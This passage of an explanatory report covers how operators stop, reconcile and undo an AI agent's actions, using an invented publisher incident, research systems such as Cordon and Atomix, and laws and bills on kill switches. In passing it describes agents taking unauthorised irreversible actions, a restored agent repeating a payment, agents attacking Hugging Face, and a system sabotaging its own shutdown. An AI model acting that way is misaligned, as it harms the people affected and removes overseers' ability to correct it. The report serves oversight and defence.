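The last two rows show why "send an email" has no single class. *Task-State Governance* treats a mistaken notification as compensable, whereas Waghmare and Sufi count any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The stricter rule is safer for deciding what an agent may do unsupervised. After a mistake, the email's consequence matters more, because a second email can correct a wrong product name but can't undo the disclosure of a secret to 8,000 people.

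People also disagree about a tool's class because they make different assumptions about who has seen a change. Waghmare and Sufi keep a registry of 536 agent tools, whose labels they drafted with AI assistance. In a sample of 150 tools, the registry lists 31 as exactly restorable. Sufi reviewed 148 of the sample and gave that label to only two, but he mostly approved an AI system's suggestions in batches, so the gap doesn't show which labels are right. It does suggest that operators should ask what a "reversible" label assumes before accepting it. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends treating a tool as irreversible if nobody can say which class it belongs to.

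### Restoring an old revision

Restoring an earlier version can destroy work done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file, each on four small variants of the file. The first restores the whole old version. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the old, agent-edited and current versions and tries to remove only the agent's change.

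| Since the agent's edit | Whole old version | Only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has edited the file | Restores the text | Restores the text | Restores the text |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erases that person's work | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Someone edited the same line | Erases that person's work | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Leaves the file for a person to fix |

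All four variants gave the same results. The tests didn't cover two people writing at the same moment, which can happen on a busy site. For the publisher, the "only if unchanged" rule is a good default because the harness already stores a fingerprint of the agent's version of each article. A program can restore every article that still matches its fingerprint and list the rest for an editor.

An undo command can also reverse the wrong change. In a test with Git, a version-control program, a contributor saved a change after the agent had saved its own. The undo command removed the contributor's change from the branch and left the agent's in place. An operator should therefore name the exact revision to undo instead of asking for "the last one".

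Operators should look up how their platform behaves in its official documentation before they rely on it, then try it on a test post. For a publishing site, they need to know:

- which fields a revision saves, how many revisions the platform keeps, and whether restoring one notifies anybody
- how long deleted items stay in the trash, and which kinds skip it
- whether correcting or deleting a post also clears stored copies of the page, and how long those copies last otherwise
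- whether the mailing service can pause a newsletter halfway and list who has received it

### Why deleting is not undoing

Suppose an agent publishes a post at 09:00 and the publisher deletes it at 10:00. Deletion removes the post from the platform, but other systems may already have copied it. A feed reader, which regularly fetches a site's list of new posts, may keep a post it fetched at 09:10. A cache, which stores copies of pages so that they load faster, may keep delivering the post until its copy expires or somebody clears it.

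Deleting a post can make an error in it harder to correct, because people who return through an old link won't find a correction. Correcting the post at the same address is usually better. If the post contains personal data or a secret, the publisher should take it down at once and ask the owners of known copies to remove them, because every further reader adds to the harm.

Deleting can also remove more than the agent added. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, somebody added a row to a table the agent had created. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also erased that person's row. A check that compared only the state before and after would have passed. Deleting an agent's post could likewise delete readers' comments.

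Once the recipient's mail server has accepted an email, the sender can only ask for its removal, and the server may ignore the request. An "undo send" button that works for every recipient therefore has to delay sending the message.

### The response in seven steps

The following procedure assumes that the mailing service sends ten copies a second and can pause a newsletter. The times and outcomes are part of the same invented example.

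1. **Block new actions.** At 10:00, the publisher stops the harness and switches off the timer that would start the next run. The 149 untouched articles are now safe.
2. **Freeze what somebody can still hold.** The newsletter comes first because it does more damage every second. The pause takes effect at 10:02, after another 1,200 copies have gone out. The managing editor then sets the two scheduled posts back to drafts. The publisher leaves the agent's browser open if it has one, since closing it can lose unsaved work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with three browsers, reopening a closed tab never brought back unsaved text from a formatted-text editor.
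3. **List what is in flight.** The harness log shows the 30 queued edits and the one to article 121, which got no reply. The capability inventory adds effects that the agent's log may not show, such as the newsletter attached to a post.
4. **Ask each platform for its state.** Checking the platform's own state to establish which actions took effect is called reconciliation. The platform reports 30 edits waiting. The mailing service reports 9,200 copies sent and 10,800 paused, with a list of recipients. The publisher keeps the agent's login valid until this step is finished, in case the platform requires it.
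5. **Wait or isolate.** The publisher can't withdraw the 30 edits, so it waits for the queue to empty, which happens at 10:05. Meanwhile, it disconnects any service that automatically shares changed articles. Waiting alone is enough when the delay is short and the harm isn't growing.
6. **Compensate.** A simple program with its own login, and no language model, restores each article that still matches the agent's version. Journalists have edited six of the 120 articles since, so an editor corrects those by hand.
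7. **Verify.** Somebody reads a sample of the restored articles without logging in, as a reader would, and checks that the totals come to 300 articles and 20,000 subscribers.

Restoring one of the 30 queued articles at 10:01 would have changed nothing, because the article still had its old text. The queued edit would have inserted the wrong name a few minutes later, after the publisher had marked the article as done.

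| Part of the job | At 10:00 | At 11:30 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 changed articles | Wrong name live | 114 restored by the program, 6 corrected by hand |
| 30 queued edits | Waiting on the platform | All took effect; the program restored all 30 articles |
| Article 121 | Unknown | Old text, but the outcome is still unknown; next check at 14:00 |
| 149 untouched articles | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 2 scheduled posts | Due at 12:00 | Drafts |
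| Newsletter | 8,000 sent, 12,000 to go | 9,200 sent and followed by a correction; 10,800 never sent |

The publisher has corrected 150 articles, but not everything is fixed. Readers saw some of those articles with the wrong name, 9,200 people received an email they shouldn't have, and one edit could still arrive. *Task-State Governance* recommends that an undo screen preview which steps it would restore and mark the effects it can't compensate for. A second post on tianpan.co (2026) also recommends reporting, after a stop, which compensations have succeeded and which are still under way.

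### Why checking comes before retrying

Retrying an action before reconciliation means guessing what has already happened. Suppose the newsletter had been correct and the connection to the mailing service had broken after 8,000 copies were sent. If the publisher resent it to all 20,000 subscribers, 8,000 people would get it twice. With a list of the people who had already received it, the publisher could send it only to the remaining 12,000. An idempotency key would also help avoid duplicates if the service used it to recognise the original job.

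Compensating actions can run twice in the same way. If a refund gets no reply and the operator resends it, the customer may receive the money twice. A correction email sent to the whole subscriber list would also reach 10,800 people who never saw the mistake. Restoring an article's full text is safer to repeat because it produces the same article each time, but a late repeat can still overwrite an edit that someone made in between.

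### Sagas and the order of compensation

The usual way to undo a job with many steps comes from database research. Long transactions hold on to database resources that shorter ones need. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed dividing a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, that can interleave with other transactions. The database system guarantees that either all the smaller transactions finish or compensating transactions amend the part that was done.

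Suppose a saga has three steps, *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃, and that *C*₁ and *C*₂ compensate for the first two. If *T*₃ fails without taking effect, the system runs *C*₂ and then *C*₁. The drawback is that others can see and use the results of *T*₁ before the saga finishes, just as readers saw the first changed articles while the agent was still working.

Undoing steps in reverse order makes sense when later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, a travel agent's software would cancel an airport transfer before the flight it connects to. But Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software developers, says that the order needn't be exactly reversed, and that changes to the data most sensitive to inconsistency may have to be undone first.

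The publisher's run is a case where strict reversal would be a mistake. At ten copies a second, the newsletter started at about 09:47, after most of the article edits. In reverse order, the correction email would go out before the publisher had restored most of the articles, and subscribers who followed its links would find the wrong name again. A better order is:

1. Restore the articles that the newsletter links to.
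2. Restore the other articles that nobody has edited since.
3. Correct the remaining six by hand.
4. Send the correction to the 9,200 recipients.
5. Reconnect the services that share articles.

Sometimes it is better to fix a problem and continue than to undo the completed steps. In Microsoft's example, a customer has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel. Offering another hotel is preferable to cancelling the flights, and the customer should make that choice. The publisher could also correct the product name directly in the 150 articles, but restoring the old text first is safer, because a program that replaced every occurrence of the wrong name would also change sentences that are really about the other product.

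Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* adds the idea of a pivot, the step that marks the point of no return. After it, the system has to complete the remaining steps, so they should be safe to repeat. The publisher's pivot was sending the newsletter, which the agent did before anybody had checked the articles.

### When compensation fails or does harm

A serious objection to sagas is that compensation is also an action on somebody else's system, so it has its own commit point and can fail. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference on connecting business software, gives the example of a bank that tries to reverse a credit after the account's owner has withdrawn the money. Even a successful reversal leaves two transfers in the records.

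Compensation can also do harm even when it works. According to tianpan.co, cancelling a meeting can notify every invitee. A correction email is a second unrequested email, and it may draw attention to a mistake that most subscribers hadn't noticed. If the wrong name appeared only in a footnote, the publisher might reasonably correct the articles without emailing subscribers again, but subscribers need the correction if the mistake could lead them to order the wrong product.

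Compensation is still useful despite these problems, but it needs safeguards. Microsoft advises developers to record progress so that a failed compensation can resume where it stopped, make each step safe to repeat, and alert a person with details when automatic recovery fails. High-impact decisions should go to a person from the start.

The agent that caused the problem shouldn't be in charge of the repair. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs to their first errors. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. An operator who tells an agent to repair the damage it caused therefore has little reason to assume that it did.

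### Systems that hold effects back

Several research systems from 2026 try to avoid compensation by delaying effects. *Cordon* changes local files in a separate copy and puts outward actions, such as messages, in an outbox. After checking the task as a whole, it either releases the approved actions and applies the file changes, or discards both. An outbox would have kept the publisher's newsletter on its own computers until the end of the run, provided the harness detected that publishing the post would also send email.

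The outbox rules also call for manual review if a crash interrupts a command partway through. Cordon resends a dispatched action only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. The publisher needs this check before resending a newsletter.

In 45 risky workflows, agents without protection caused the harmful effect every time. Adapters based on existing defences prevented 14 of these effects, while Cordon prevented all 45. Cordon's developers built the workflows around the risks it addresses, so it may be less effective on other tasks.

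*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles effects according to their class. In its holiday-booking example, the system makes the hotel, flight and car reservations immediately, since it can cancel them, but holds the confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, the system discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order of dependency. It reports an outcome as "leaked" if an irreversible effect had already occurred, and as "unresolved" if, for example, a compensating action failed.

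In a test with 500 invalid and 500 valid emails, Atomix held back all the invalid ones and released all the valid ones. This requires someone to have classified email as irreversible. Atomix also can't ensure that releases to two different services either both succeed or both fail, so if it has to send an email and a payment, one may go through while the other fails.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, which compares the changes a database command makes with the changes somebody approved, before the database makes them permanent. In its worked example, a command on an invoice doesn't match the approval, so the system rolls back both writes, including one to a table of notifications. It also saves the decision to halt, so that newly started processes can read it. EffectMatch needs a database that can hold changes for inspection, so it doesn't work on a website that applies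 them immediately.

Other systems store what they need for a later repair. Microsoft describes software that records a compensating action for each completed step, then sends the recorded commands when it has to undo the job. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) offers recovery from a log as an extension to agent frameworks, which users can switch on without changing their agents' code. Such tools are still uncommon in research. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

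### Restoring a checkpoint can repeat an effect

In the Airlock tests, LangGraph repeated external actions when it restarted from a saved state, or checkpoint. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's memory but changes nothing on the platform, so an agent restored to a 09:45 checkpoint would have no record of starting the newsletter at 09:47.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent with a simulated bank. After the agent had transferred money, they restored it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent made the transfer again in all ten trials, compared with none of ten trials without a restore. The bank could detect duplicates, but the agent wrote a new reference number each time, so the bank accepted the repeat as a new payment. The experiment used one model and simulated services, so it shows how the fault can occur, but not how often it does in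 business use.

A proposed remedy is to record each irreversible effect outside the agent. If the agent requested the same payment again after a restore, the system would return the recorded result without paying again. If it requested a different payment, the system would stop and ask. This remedy had not been built, and the language model that compares the requests could misjudge whether they match. More simply, the harness can already store each action's key outside the checkpoint and refuse to send a second newsletter for the same run.

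A restored agent may also hold an approval it has already used. Whoever restores the agent should cancel its earlier approvals, and the service that accepts approvals should keep its own record of which ones have been used.

Restoring an agent to its earlier state often wouldn't solve the original problem either. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the plan or policy was at fault, and the restored agent would have followed it again. If the publisher's instruction contained the wrong product name, a restored agent would insert it again.

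### Budgets while an outcome is unknown

An agent that spends money raises another question about unknown outcomes. Suppose the publisher gives an agent €500 for stock photographs. The agent orders one for €300 and gets no reply. The budget software had reserved the €300 before sending the order, and now has to keep the reservation or release it. The amount available is:

available = budget − confirmed spending − reservations

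If the software keeps €300 reserved for the first order, the agent has €200 left and can't buy a €250 photograph, even though the seller may never have received that order. If the software releases the €300, the agent again has €500 to spend, and total spending could reach €800 if the first order went through.

Letting a reservation of money expire automatically is risky when the action cannot be cancelled. Microsoft suggests placing a short-term lock with a timeout on each resource a job needs, and finishing the job before the locks expire. This works if the outcome is known by then. Otherwise, the expiring lock frees the money even though nobody has established whether the agent spent it, so the timeout should alert a person instead.

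The operator can safely release the €300 once the seller confirms that no order exists and that a delayed request can no longer create one. Until then, releasing the money and ordering again makes sense only if *p* × *D* is less than *W*, where *p* is the probability that the first order went through, *D* is the loss from a second purchase and *W* is the cost of waiting. If *p* is 40% and the seller won't take back a second photograph, the expected loss is €120, so waiting would have to cost more than that. The probability is usually a guess, so operators should lean towards holding the money when the purchase is large. If the work is urgent, a person can add €300 to the budget, knowing that spending could reach €800.

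The same rule applies to limits that aren't about money. If the agent is allowed only one newsletter per run and the mailing service doesn't reply, the harness should count that newsletter as sent until somebody checks whether it went out. When several agents share the limit, their shared record has to count it too.

### Choices to make before the run

Wang and colleagues, who classified the 695 incidents, conclude that what people can stop and undo depends critically on how the agent is deployed, not only on the model. Four choices would have helped the publisher, though each has a drawback.

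If the corrections had been held as unpublished drafts by default, the publisher could have undone the job by discarding them. However, somebody would have had to check and publish the drafts. Until then, 300 articles would have kept the outdated name, and some drafts would have gone stale as journalists edited the live versions.

Microsoft recommends placing irreversible steps after all critical checks have succeeded. The publisher's harness could have held the newsletter until an editor had approved a sample of the articles. This delay does little harm when the newsletter isn't urgent.

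Delayed sending prevents an effect only if the delay is longer than the time people need to notice a problem and react. A 30-minute hold would have stopped the whole newsletter from going out, because sending started at about 09:47 and somebody noticed the problem at 10:00. The same hold on article edits would have helped much less. The agent had been making the error since 08:45, so about 90 of its 151 edits would have left the hold before 10:00.

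The publisher could have sent the newsletter to a small batch of 500 people, waited 30 minutes and then sent the rest. By 10:00, only 500 people would have received it instead of 8,000, and the full mailing would have taken about an hour instead of 33 minutes. Pausing for ten minutes after every 500 copies would have extended the mailing to about seven hours, with little extra protection if the first batch already showed the problem. A first batch of ten articles would have been ready by about 08:50, and an editor who read them would probably have spotted the wrong name.

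Operators can also require approval according to an action's class, but this doesn't necessarily reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a policy to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks. It would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler policy that distinguished reading from writing. Operators who want fewer interruptions have to make more actions reversible, for example by letting the agent write drafts freely and requiring approval only before it publishes.

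For the publisher's job, the best combination is to start with a batch of ten articles and check it, save the rest as drafts, and send the newsletter last, starting with a batch of 500. That would have taken an editor perhaps an hour. A newsroom can't accept a 30-minute delay for breaking news emails, so a person needs to approve the message before the first copy goes out.

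## Who may stop an agent, and what the law requires

A person can have the ability to stop an agent without the authority to do so, and vice versa. The ability is technical and requires a working control that the person can reach. The authority is a right or duty to use that control, which can come from a job description, a contract or a statute.

Suppose a support worker at the publisher reads the first complaint about the newsletter at 09:50. He has a login at the mailing service for handling unsubscribe requests, and he can see a pause button there. But the publisher's rules let only the managing editor halt a mailing, and she doesn't see his message until 10:00. At ten copies a second, another 6,000 emails go out in the meantime. The managing editor clearly has the right to stop the 30 queued edits too, but the platform gives her no way to do it.

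| Who | What they know | What they are able to stop | Their authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader | The article names the wrong product | Nothing | None |
| The support worker | Subscribers are complaining | The newsletter | None under the publisher's rules |
| The managing editor | Whatever staff tell her | The agent, the newsletter and the two posts | Full, within the publisher's own accounts |
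| The platform | Which edits are waiting, but not that they are wrong | The 30 edits and the agent's account | Its contract with the publisher |
| The model provider | What the harness sends to the model | New output from the model | Its terms of service |
| The state | Usually nothing until someone reports it | Nothing directly; it has to order somebody else | Only what a statute grants |

The publisher can solve the support worker's problem without new software. It could let anyone with access to the mailing service pause a newsletter after one credible complaint, but let only the managing editor resume or cancel it. A mistaken pause does little harm because the editor can resume the mailing.

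Permission to stop an agent doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who got caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and later died. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though any of them could have. So the publisher should also name one person on each shift who has to act.

### Platforms, model providers and the state

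A platform that can block an agent doesn't automatically have the right to do so. Perez expects disputes over this to start from older cases about automated visitors. In one, LinkedIn blocked the company hiQ from collecting data on its site. hiQ won a preliminary injunction against the block, which an appeals court upheld twice. More than five years after the dispute began, a court accepted LinkedIn's contractual ban on such collection. Clear terms of service are therefore a safer basis for blocking an agent than the technical ability to block it alone. Operators should also read those terms and ask the platform beforehand whether its staff will remove queued work in an emergency.

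In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access didn't return until 1 July. The government claimed the authority to order the stop, but only the company could carry it out, and operators whose agents ran on those models had no say. The order was an export-control measure, and Perez finds no American law written for AI that gives an official the power to halt a running system.

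### What 1,213 incidents show

Perez studied 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms, to find out whether the ability or the authority to stop a system is more often missing. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded every incident for whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez excluded 187 incidents based on the first judgment, leaving 1,213.

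Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, about 80%. A company withdrawing its product after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. Companies decided on 76, government agencies or executives ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34 by cutting the system off.

No incident was coded as impossible to stop in principle. Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 had one available that nobody used. In the other 632, a stop was possible but lacked either legal or institutional authority (506 incidents, or 80%) or technology (126). These shares differ sharply between groups of incidents. The table divides the 632 first by harm and then by the system's autonomy.

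| Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that aren't agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

For agentic systems, then, the gaps were mostly technical. But Perez counts any system that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision as agentic, including self-driving cars. The 30 technical gaps involve 15 vehicles, eight robots, one other system and only six software agents, so the result applies more to cars and robots than to agents that edit websites. The publisher's case is both agentic and informational, and it has both kinds of gap. The support worker lacks authority, and the managing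 editor lacks a control for the queue.

Perez reports several limitations. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to be reported, so 80% isn't the failure rate of stops in general. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed about 80% of the time on what stopped the system in the retained incidents, but only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. He also re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, and changed five.

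The split between legal and technical gaps is less certain still, because no figure exists for how often the models agreed on it. One coding rule also pushed the overall result towards "legal" by treating deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps, even though the coding instructions recorded that reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible. The agentic result depends much less on that rule, but it rests on 35 incidents and on the least reliable of the classifications. Perez also didn't register the breakdown in the table beforehand. The contrast between cars and deepfakes is large enough to believe, but the exact percentages are too uncertain to guide policy.

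### Seven binding rules among forty

Perez also surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own frameworks. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or make it possible to stop it: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. The survey doesn't cover every country, and some of the laws it counts are not yet in force.

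Most of the seven laws apply to a service, a licence or a product's place on the market. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The Korean act comes closest to covering an ordinary operator, because it lets the head of any central government agency require even a user to activate an emergency shutdown. The agency head may do so only to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, so a wrong product name wouldn't qualify. None of the seven fully sets out how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

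### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The people who oversee such a system must be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Building this in is the responsibility of the provider, the company that places the system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Article 26(5) applies to the deployer, usually the operator in this report's terms. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

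No public authority may use the Article 14 stop button itself. Authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a system, but Perez points out that the Act mainly sets the order in which the parties inform one another and doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. The Act also doesn't define a "safe state". If the publisher's agent were a high-risk system and halted at once with 30 edits still in the platform's queue, it would be unclear under the Act whether that state was safe.

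These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

An agent that corrects product names almost certainly isn't high-risk, so neither article would bind the publisher. If the publisher used an agent to rank job applicants, it would have the deployer's duty to suspend. If it put its own name on that system or modified it substantially, it would take on the provider's duties as well. So the duty to provide a stop can pass to a company less able to stop the system than the one that built it.

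### American bills and the California order

The AI Kill Switch Act is the most detailed American proposal. As of 26 November 2026, it was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. The bill covers a system only if the computing power to train it would cost more than $100 million and the company that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop or shut down the system, and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

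The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security issue an order to a company after an incident such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown, or unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the orders could start with limited steps, such as restricting access or disabling one capability. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records and confirm that it had complied. The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it, because that attack began in an internal test and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing.

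Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and leave its use to the companies. On 16 September, Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's attempt to pass it by unanimous consent, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Senate could still take up the bill through its regular procedure.

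The Stop Rogue AI Act, the proposal most relevant to ordinary operators, would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines on how organisations should track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Its sponsors announced it on 9 September but had not formally introduced it a week later, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

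On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order telling two state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether the law should require a kill switch for frontier models (the most capable ones), with independent checks that it works. The order itself doesn't require a switch, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* makes clear. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required one.

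| Measure | Status | Whom it would bind | Does it reach the publisher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Only if it provides such a system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Law; same dates | Deployers of high-risk systems | Only if it uses such a system |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee in late November 2026 | Developers above both thresholds | No, but it could lose access to a model |
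| AI Emergency Button Act | Fast-track attempt blocked on 16 September 2026 | Companies that sell advanced models | No |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced; not introduced by 16 September 2026 | Nobody directly; it would produce guidelines | Yes, as guidance |
| California's order | Signed on 18 September 2026 | State agencies | No; the switch it asks about is for frontier developers |

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and both parties have shown interest in kill switches. But the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under a divided government, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Before the election, President Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).

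### Revocation as the legal end of an agent's authority

Revoking a credential makes a platform refuse the agent's requests, but it doesn't settle whether the agent still has legal authority to act for its operator. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose that revocation should also end that authority. In their design, an independent registry ties each agent to a person or company that is accountable for it. Machine-readable legal instruments set out what the agent may do, and software evaluates them each time the agent acts.

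Suppose a publisher ends its photo-buying agent's authority at 10:00, and at 10:20 the agent orders a €300 photograph with a token that still works. The seller can tell from the token only that the login is valid. With a registry entry for the agent, the seller could have checked before accepting the order and seen that the agent's authority had ended. The publisher might still have to pay, because many legal systems protect a seller who reasonably believed that an agent had authority.

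A change in legal status wouldn't stop the two posts due at noon unless the platform checked the registry before publishing them. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and leave empirical testing as an open question.

Published incidents show agents taking unauthorised and irreversible actions, so a company should foresee harm of that kind. Blycha and colleagues therefore argue that, even without new law, a responsible director couldn't approve such an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority. A court might disagree, but operators shouldn't expect to blame the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

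### Whether the law should require a stop

The best argument for a legal duty is that a stop mechanism has to exist before an emergency, and companies may not build one voluntarily. Perez examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running. Congress set a precedent for such a duty in 1893, when it required railways to fit continuous brakes so that the driver could control a train's speed. Another argument is that people outside the company also bear the harm. Hugging Face stopped the July attack on its systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

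Opponents worry about disruption. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The Kill Switch Act's thresholds would exclude most such software, but many businesses may depend on the few models it would still cover. As the withdrawal in June showed, an order aimed at some users can cut off all of them. California's vetoed bill would at least have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

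The power to stop an agent can also be misused. An attacker who impersonates the authorised person could shut down a service, so Perez argues that the system must authenticate each command and check that the sender is allowed to give it. A government could also stop a company for bad reasons or without disclosing its reasons. In June, the government cited a way around the models' safeguards but gave no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic disputed that the evidence justified the order. Perez would require emergency orders to name the activity, state reasons, set conditions for restarting and expire unless renewed. Those affected would also get a prompt review.

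Requiring companies to maintain a working stop is easier to justify than giving a government the power to order one. Even a badly run government can do little harm with such a requirement, and testing a stop costs far less than an incident that nobody can halt. The power to order a stop needs the limits that Perez describes before anyone uses it. That power would also do little about mistakes like the publisher's, because the Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident and the mailing service takes only about 33 minutes to email all 20,000 subscribers.
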